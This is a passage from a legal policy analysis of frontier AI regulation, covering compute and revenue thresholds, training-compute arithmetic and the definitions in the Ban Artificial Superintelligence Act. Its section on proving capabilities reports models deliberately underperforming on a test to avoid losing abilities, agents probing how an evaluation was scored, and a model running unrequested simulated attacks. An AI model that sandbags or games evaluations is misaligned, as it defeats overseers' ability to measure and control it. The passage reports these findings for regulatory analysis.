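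That narrower license still needs a test that works for each danger it covers, and there is no accepted test for loss of control. Some people who accept this say the state should not license what it can't evaluate, and should audit companies and gather evidence in the meantime. Others say companies should not build models that nobody can evaluate. Either conclusion can follow, as the bottom row of the table shows, because when the test is useless, the choice depends entirely on how bad a dangerous release would be compared with the loss of a safe one. Supporters of licensing have to argue that the test is of some use, but they don't have to claim that it is good. Even the test that catches half of the dangerous models and fails 30% of the safe ones makes a license the best choice when H is between about 29 and 69 times C.

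### Using the instruments in sequence

A statute could also stop new models now and switch to licensing once the test is good enough. Suppose H is 100 times C and today's test is the one that catches half of the dangerous models. The moratorium is then better, because 100 is above the threshold of 68.6. If an improved test catches 80% and wrongly fails only 10%, the threshold rises to 220.5 and the license becomes better. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a somewhat similar structure, since its pause would last until a new federal agency exists.

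A law that replaces a moratorium with licensing once a test is ready has to say who decides that the test is good enough. If the agency alone decides and never approves a test, the moratorium becomes a ban in practice. Companies waiting to sell their models would also press the agency to accept a weak test. A fixed end date would keep the moratorium from becoming a ban, but licensing would then begin whether or not the test worked.

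The opposite order starts with a light instrument and tightens it later. Anthropic suggests policymakers could begin this way and revisit the choice as models become more capable and independent evaluators gain experience. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, perhaps soon, and that stricter measures might then be necessary. Ball would begin by having private auditors check whole companies against their own safety plans, and hopes the auditors' experience would produce common standards after a few years.

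This order makes sense if today's models can do only moderate harm and the tests will improve with use. But tightening the law later may require a second act of Congress, and Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act. A drafter can reduce the risk of delay by writing the stricter stage into the first law and having it take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

The trigger should depend on what the next stage needs to work. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint on similar grounds, because Congress could displace state laws quickly while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. A licensing duty could instead begin 90 days after the agency publishes a test that outside experts have validated, and the earlier rules would stay in force until the duty begins.

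## Setting the thresholds: compute, revenue and company

A law that imposes a license, a moratorium or a performance standard has to define which companies must comply. Frontier AI laws mostly use training compute to determine which models are covered and revenue to determine which developers have heavier duties. A company already knows its revenue, but it has to calculate its training compute, and the laws differ on what counts toward the total.

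### The numbers in current texts

Most American texts now share California's wording, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to the other two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute figure but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue.

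| Text | Status in December 2026 | Which models | Which developers carry heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same $500 million test |
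| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety-plan and audit duties start in 2028 | Same wording as California | Same $500 million test |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Pending in the House | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
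| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | No revenue test |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on July 23. The rewrite that Representative Trahan summarized in November could still change the figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three matching states have already set a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide.

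All four American texts apply only to a "foundation model", a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This excludes a very large weather-forecasting model, which a compute threshold alone would cover.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding shows models become dangerous at 10^26. Most supporters of S.B. 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to reach the generation of models after GPT-4. Biden's executive order, since revoked, also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so one text can set different thresholds for different dangers.

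The European threshold, by contrast, only creates a presumption. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The American texts have no such procedure, so a developer just over their 10^26 threshold is covered and one just under it is not, however capable their models are.

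A drafter should also check how the number appears in print and when copied. Text copied from the FRONTIER Act's PDF reads "10✖26", and the Illinois figure comes out as "1026". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has the right figure, but it is not the law. Adding the number in words, "one hundred septillion", would remove the ambiguity.

### Calculating a model's training compute

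For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those.

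Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, and assume that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 8.8 × 10^24

This is 12% below the EU threshold and about one-eleventh of 10^26. Training on roughly 4 trillion more tokens would push the model over the EU threshold. Passing 10^26 with the same design would require about 340 trillion tokens in total.

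A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they actually reached. Suppose 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days. At 40% of top speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, but at 25% they perform about 9.7 × 10^25, which is below it. An inspector who could count the chips but not measure how heavily they were used couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

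The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept either method and allow an error of 30%. An error less than half that size would move the example model across the threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that this later training took an estimated 10 to 20% of total training compute, up from roughly 1% when governments first adopted compute thresholds. Many observers expected the share to grow. For the example model, a 10% share would bring the total to 9.8 × 10^24, still under the EU line, while a 20% share would bring it to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the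 line.

The American texts do count this work. They add any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model) and reinforcement learning to the original training run. California's list ends with "other material modifications". The FRONTIER Act's list ends with "other substantial modification", but the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. A developer could therefore do months of extra pretraining, leave the deployment unchanged, and argue that the extra training doesn't count.

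Synthetic data is harder to classify. Developers often train one model on text generated by another. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 400 billion active parameters would use about 4 × 10^24 operations to generate 5 trillion tokens. Adding that to the example gives 1.3 × 10^25. The EU rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The American texts don't mention it, but a regulator could argue that it counts anyway, because the texts list items the total includes without stating that the list is complete.

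In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Cooley reports that the March amendment removed this rule. A developer can now distill a frontier model into one that takes a hundredth of the compute, and the smaller model won't count as a frontier model in New York, however capable it is.

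When one company fine-tunes another's model, it can be unclear whose operations count. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. The original training took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the startup adds 10^23 of its own. In California the result is a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the startup is probably not a "frontier developer", because that definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the FRONTIER Act leave those words out, so under either one the startup would have to argue that the original developer's operations are not its own.

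Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A version of S.B. 1047 used nearly the same proportion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations.

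None of these laws counts the computing that a model uses to answer questions. This began to matter in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it runs for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below S.B. 1047's threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A drafter can't easily add this computing to the total, because a developer doesn't know at the end of training how long customers will run the model on each question. And if future models keep learning while people use them, there may be no clear point at which training ends.

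Repeated computation is a smaller problem, but it could decide a close case. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy. If a run needed 9.7 × 10^25 operations and the restarts repeated 5% of them, the developer would have performed 1.02 × 10^26, enough to cross a threshold of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among the questions that drafters of a compute threshold have to settle, and they warn that two states with the same wording could answer it differently. Counting every operation, useful or not, would be crude, but an inspector could check the total against chip records.

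### How the threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI researchers, estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

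The table below starts with an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today and shows what it would take later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, a model with that ability would fall below even the EU threshold in a little over two years. At the sixfold rate it would take about 15 months, and at the slowest rate almost four years.

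These rates could be too high for the models that matter most here. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain depended on scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a small developer copying last year's frontier model would need more compute than the table shows. But the estimates leave out distillation and longer thinking time, which both help small models.

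The best model at a given time doesn't always use the most training compute either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns. A threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so the dip may have been temporary.

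Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models cross any fixed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that this reduces the risk of missing dangerous models, but they worry that regulators with few technical staff would spend their time on companies well behind the frontier. So a fixed threshold can cover some models unnecessarily and miss dangerous ones in the same year.

S.B. 1047 tried to deal with the excess through a $100 million cost test based on average cloud prices. If 10^26 operations initially cost exactly $100 million and prices halved, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 before the law applied. The test therefore raised the compute threshold automatically as chips got cheaper. That helps with models that have become ordinary, but better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which would call for a lower threshold. New York dropped its own $100 million test in the March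 amendment.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly replace compute thresholds with a spending threshold. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because a lapse in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous.

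Part of their argument is that many dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with well below 10^26 operations. Rules about the properties of large models would miss these cases.

They also argue that a spending test would need less maintenance. They counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025 and expect that group and its budgets to change more slowly than its models do. A legislator without technical training can follow those changes. If the duty falls on the company, nobody needs to decide whether an updated model is "new".

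The argument works well for laws that make companies publish safety plans or hire auditors, because a company can do those things for all its models together. It works less well for a license to train a model or a moratorium on training. Such a law forbids a particular act, so the drafter still has to say which training runs it covers, and a spending test would only identify which companies the regulator should watch.

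The obvious gap is new entrants, since a company with a better method might build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that covering the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they think it would still be necessary. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

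Open-weight releases widen the gap. The law can regulate a large developer until it publishes a model, but a small company that later removes the model's safeguards will spend far less than $1 billion. California's compute test probably doesn't cover that company either, for the reason given above. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention restrictions on possessing powerful models as a last resort, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

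Spending also needs counting rules. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats them in its accounts. Companies could dispute which amounts are attributable almost as much as they could dispute compute counts. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a data center that both trains models and serves customers. If it attributes 30% of the cost to training, the amount counted is $900 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold, but at 40% it is $1.2 billion, which is above it.

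Revenue is easier to audit but less closely tied to the danger. A laboratory could raise $20 billion from investors, train the most capable model in the world and sell nothing. California would class it as a frontier developer but exempt it from the heavier duties because it had no revenue. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because its tiers require high revenue as well as high spending. A laboratory that spent $30 billion over three years and earned $4 billion would not be "very large", so it would avoid the bill's strictest outside assessments.

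The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act limited even the basic category of frontier developer to those with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill applied that threshold only to the "large" tier, which brought laboratories with little or no revenue back under the basic duties.

Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter of the July bill, praised it for tying coverage to large research and development investments, in a statement quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. His description makes the bill sound closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than it is, because every tier also requires a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion a year on models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would not fall into any tier.

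Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers that require a company to pass both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, as well as triggers that require only one of the two. For a law about companies' conduct, requiring only one looks better. The law would then cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year, so a company would have to stay below both thresholds to avoid it.

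### Stopping companies from splitting up

A company near a threshold has a reason to split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. They add that courts can already treat related companies as one, for example by piercing the corporate veil, which makes owners liable for a company's obligations. Still, a statute that explicitly combines the spending of related companies leaves less to dispute.

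California and Illinois do this by counting the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries." The FRONTIER Act's definition covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that another entity controls in that way. Read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might look past the wording because the result would be absurd, but adding California's "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

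Spin-offs are harder because none of the three definition sections explains what "control" means. If a parent company distributes most of its laboratory's shares to investors and keeps 20%, it is unclear whether it still controls the laboratory. US banking law treats ownership of 25% of a company's voting shares as control. A frontier AI law could borrow that figure and add other signs of control, such as the right to appoint directors or an exclusive contract to supply computing power.

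Affiliate rules in these texts add up money but not compute. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to unrelated company B, which adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but A never trained a frontier model, and B can say that it used only a fifth of the threshold, which might be enough to escape California's law. In Illinois, the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat A and B as one developer if they had planned the sale to avoid the law.

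The choice of measurement period can let a company delay or avoid heavier duties. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows past $500 million in February may not take on those duties until the following January. The FRONTIER Act applies its test to the previous 36 months on the first day of every month, so a company couldn't drop out of a tier by delaying a few invoices in December.

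A compute threshold also has a timing problem. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a model halfway through its training run doesn't yet qualify. California addresses this by covering a person who "intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. A law that licenses or forbids training would need similar wording because it must apply before the run starts. The regulator would then have to prove intent, presumably from budgets and chip orders.

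A drafter could also write a general clause, such as "A person may not divide a training run, a model or a business in order to avoid this Act." It would cover schemes that nobody had thought of, but enforcing it would require proving why a company organized itself as it did.

### Changing the number later

Bommasani and colleagues advised California to plan for changes to both the metric and its value. Some texts now provide for part of this, in quite different ways.

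In the EU, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027, but nothing changes unless the legislature passes another law. The department has to consider whether a developer could know before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are good criteria for any threshold, and compute meets them better than most measures of ability do. Illinois also relies on recommendations, starting in 2029.

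An earlier version of S.B. 1047 would have given the regulator more power by letting a new Frontier Model Division set the compute threshold from 2027. The $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute.

The FRONTIER Act lets an Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" the thresholds but not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's next paragraph, which instructs the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the threshold should be lowered, but the Under Secretary couldn't do so. The review every two years also covers only whether an increase is warranted.

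A sponsor might defend the limit as protection for small companies, which would otherwise worry that an official could bring them under the law. Congress may also prefer to decide for itself whom the law covers, and courts limit how much of that decision it can delegate. But Congress can be slow, and if efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nine during a two-year wait for a new statute. A compromise would let the Under Secretary lower the compute figure within a range fixed in the statute, perhaps down to 10^25, after publishing evidence that smaller models had become dangerous. The bill's existing 180-day delay would then give newly covered companies time to prepare.

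The bill's cross-references need repair before anyone uses the updating power. The section on updating refers to "subsections (l)", "(o)" and "(v)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. The letters' positions in the alphabet match the correct paragraphs (12, 15 and 22), so a court would probably work out what Congress meant.

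## Defining a forbidden capability or superintelligence

If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, a regulator can license the model under a licensing law, or the legislature can end the pause under a moratorium. A permanent ban gives nobody the job of correcting such mistakes. If Congress permanently banned training runs above 10^25 operations, it would outlaw models that companies already sell and, as algorithms improved, miss dangerous models trained below the threshold. A sponsor who wants to ban superintelligence permanently therefore has to define it by what it can do.

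The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's temporary pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and its permanent ban applies to systems with certain abilities. The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither bill has become law.

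A developer can estimate how many operations a model's training will take before it starts, but a court deciding whether a system "exceeds human cognitive performance" must first settle which humans to compare it with, on which tasks, and under what test conditions. Ordinary usage won't settle these questions, because "super intelligence" can also mean AI of any kind, including a spam filter. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

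### What changed in September 2026

The definition changed between September 3, when Sanders announced the Act, and September 23, when he introduced it. The earlier wording comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar. Orlando Advocate reprinted the later press release. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as introduced.

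In all three versions, the ban applies to a system that meets either of two tests. The performance test compares the system with humans, and the disempowerment test covers systems that could take power away from humanity.

| | Summary, September 3 | Release, September 23 | Introduced bill, as Stan describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" | Beats them |
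| How widely | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" | Most domains or tasks |
| Systems that fall just short | Covered if they "can easily be modified" | No such words | No such words |
| Threat to humanity | "plan and execute the disempowerment" | "destroy or disempower" | Plan and carry out destruction or disempowerment |
| Threat to government | "overthrowing or undermining" | "overthrowing" | No such words |

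The introduced bill follows the release on the main points. Without the word "match", the ban no longer covers a system that does most work about as well as a person. Many people call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence usually means something beyond it. The September 3 wording would have banned both AGI and superintelligence.

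"Most" is a stricter test than "a broad range". A system that beat humans in 30 domains out of 100 would arguably do so across a broad range, but "most" would require at least 51. Neither version lists the domains, so lawyers would argue over how to count them. Suppose a system beats humans in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, law and programming, but not in negotiation, management, teaching or running a household. A prosecutor would count six domains out of ten. The defense would treat the first four as one domain, science, and count three out of seven.

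Stan's version adds "or tasks", which helps the prosecutor because there are far more tasks than domains. Whoever writes the list can split office work into hundreds of tasks.

The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" would have covered a model that did not meet the definition on its own but did once someone connected it to better software. Without them, a company could stop developing a model one step short of the definition and leave that step to its customers. But including them makes the company responsible for modifications that it never made and may not have thought of.

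"Undermining" was the loosest word in the September 3 summary, which listed undermining the US government as a way of disempowering humanity. A prosecutor could have applied the word to a model that broke into one federal agency's computers, a case that "overthrowing" excludes.

The release also shortened the disempowerment test, but the introduced bill seems to have kept the longer form. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP story by reporters who saw the bill first, also includes the words "plan and execute". Those words matter for an automated missile system, which might be able to destroy humanity without being able to plan.

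In a statement from his Senate office, Sanders said he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", though none of the versions in the table mentions control. Casar complained in the same release that today's models "cannot be properly controlled", so by the sponsors' own account, Sanders's wording would already cover those models.

### Would the ban cover a model already on sale?

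OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor applying the "match or exceed" test would cite that remark as the first piece of evidence.

The prosecutor would next present test results. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in September 2026 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Most adults could not solve any of them. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that humans can solve completely, Astra scored 99.9% when run with software that used OpenAI's own memory-management features. The prosecutor could also cite a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. *AI systems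 out-persuade expert humans* found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

OpenAI's lawyers would answer that three benchmarks don't cover most domains. They would point out that Astra scored only 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that the test's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, uses to compare models. The foundation also declined to describe Astra as AGI. The lawyers could cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper in which Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running an Anthropic model. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The lawyers could also note that Brockman's remark was about AGI, a term the bill doesn't use.

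Under the September 3 wording, the prosecutor has a serious case. Under the introduced wording, the defense looks stronger, but the outcome still depends on which "humans" Astra is compared with. Astra probably outperforms an average adult in most academic subjects, but probably falls short of the best specialist in most of them. A drafter could settle this by writing "exceeds the performance of a professional with ten years' experience in the field", so that both sides would at least be arguing over the same standard.

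Current models are further from meeting the disempowerment test. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported in September 2026 that, with its cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. This is alarming, but far short of overthrowing a government.

Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, thinks some executives could claim to have already passed the bill's threshold, which would make it a ban on AI in practice. TRT Haber's Turkish report *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* quotes his criticism alongside praise from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI likes the disempowerment test because it lets lawmakers describe the danger without predicting how the technology will work. Both have a point,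 since Max's objection applies mainly to the performance test. A bill with only the disempowerment test would be harder to use against today's products, but violations would also be much harder to prove.

### The precursor characteristics

The Act also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Casar presented this part of the bill as a ban on systems that display these characteristics. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

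The characteristics could be broad without doing much harm if they served as a list of warning signs, because a false alarm would lead only to an investigation. But a ban based on them would cover more than the definition of superintelligence does.

**Weapons uplift.** Anthropic conceded in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A prosecutor would quote that sentence to the jury. The defense would respond that Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, and that customers received a version with safeguards.

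Biden's 2023 executive order covered a model even if users received it with safeguards against misuse, so a company could not rely on those safeguards to argue that its model fell outside the definition. Another weakness of "uplift" is that a chemistry textbook also provides some. California's SB 53 addresses this by referring to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and by excluding information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. A drafter could copy both provisions, but companies would still have an incentive to publish less candid system cards once prosecutors start quoting them.

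**Deceiving humans.** Any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email can deceive humans, and so can a poker program that bluffs. The defense would argue that "precursor" limits the phrase to deception that could lead to superintelligence, and a court might agree. Biden's order was more precise because it referred to evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", which excludes bluffing at poker.

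**Modifying its own functions.** "Functions" could mean a model's parameters, the program around it, or its written instructions. A coding assistant that edits its own settings file would arguably qualify. But Casar's stated target is recursive self-improvement, and a model that builds its successor is not modifying itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Even if some of that code trains the next Claude, Anthropic can still say the next Claude is a different system.

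TRT Haber reports another precursor, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, which fits Casar's purpose better. But it may also describe existing models. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Whether Claude "greatly" accelerated that work depends on how fast it would have gone without Claude, which nobody can observe.

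A prosecutor would have an easier case under any of these characteristics than under the performance test. If one of them is enough for a ban, the Act would probably outlaw every current frontier model, whatever superintelligence means. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably want something narrower.

### Two other ways to define the top of the range

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's pending Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would define artificial superintelligence as AI that combines several features. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes these as the ability to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, to match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially to modify itself to get around human control.

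This excludes a system that answers every question brilliantly but does nothing until asked. It also limits self-modification to changes that help the system escape control, so editing a settings file no longer counts. But combining these requirements gives the defense more ways to win. A company could build a system with superhuman abilities in every field and argue that the system had never been able to modify itself.

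The uncertainty in the Hawley-Blumenthal definition is tolerable because the bill uses the definition to determine what a federal testing program assesses, so a mistake would lead to an unnecessary test. The same uncertainty would be a much more serious problem if a sponsor copied the definition into a criminal prohibition.

The EU's test for "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced models, not with humans. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The list includes the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, how many tasks it can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. It also includes market reach, and the Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

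A regulator can apply this definition without deciding how good a human mathematician is, and its threshold rises as models improve. It therefore suits extra duties, such as testing and incident reports. It would not work for a ban, because some model is always the most advanced and would be outlawed even if it were harmless. Market reach also has no bearing on whether a system inside a laboratory could overthrow a government.

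### Proving what a system can do

Even a better definition would leave the problem of evidence. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's general error rate will fall as they add compute, but they often can't predict when a specific ability will appear. A company could start training in good faith and have a forbidden system three months later. If the offense is "developing" superintelligence, it isn't clear when the company committed it or what it should have done to avoid it.

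A model's capability also depends on the software and tools used with it. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the software that managed its memory. Better software written a year after a model's release could make the model meet a definition it had not met before, without any change to its parameters. A statute should therefore specify whether the test applies to the model alone, to the model with the tools its developer supplies, or to the model with the best tools available at the time.

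A low score proves less than a high one. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous act, but succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The tester would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce the chance of missing the capability to 5%. Customers who ran the model a million times a day could see about 1,000 successes daily.

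These figures assume that the model tries equally hard every time, which may be false. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents warning that a high score would lead the developer to remove their abilities. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse. Newer models are also better at recognizing tests. When METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

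Nobody can run a complete experiment for the disempowerment test. A tester can check parts of the ability in simulation, such as breaking into a network or recruiting a human helper. An expert can then testify that these parts together amount to the full ability, but the opposing expert will dispute that conclusion.

### The British cloning case

In Britain, a new technology has already bypassed a statutory definition. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 controlled the use of human embryos outside the body and required a license to create or keep one. Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". This seemed safe at the time because scientists knew of no way to make a human embryo without fertilisation.

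Then in 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep. They replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult cell, and the egg began to develop without being fertilized. The same method might work with human eggs. The government took the view that the 1990 Act would cover the resulting embryos, so scientists would need a license to clone them for research.

The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, went to court to argue that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, hoping to expose the gap and force Parliament to legislate. On November 15, 2001, the High Court agreed that they were not covered. The Act's definition required fertilization to be "complete", but a cloned embryo never undergoes fertilization, and the judge would not rewrite the definition. For the time being, nothing in the Act stopped anyone from creating a cloned human embryo and placing it in a woman's womb.

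Nineteen days after the judgment, on December 4, the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law. Its main provision, a single sentence, makes it an offense to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The Act did not regulate cloning for research.

The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court in January 2002, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously upheld the reversal in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had been concerned with live human embryos and had mentioned fertilization only to specify when protection began. In his view, Parliament could not rationally have wanted to leave an identical organism unregulated because it had been made differently. He said a court could not extend an act about dogs to cats, but could apply it to animals now regarded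 as dogs that were not regarded as dogs when the act was passed.

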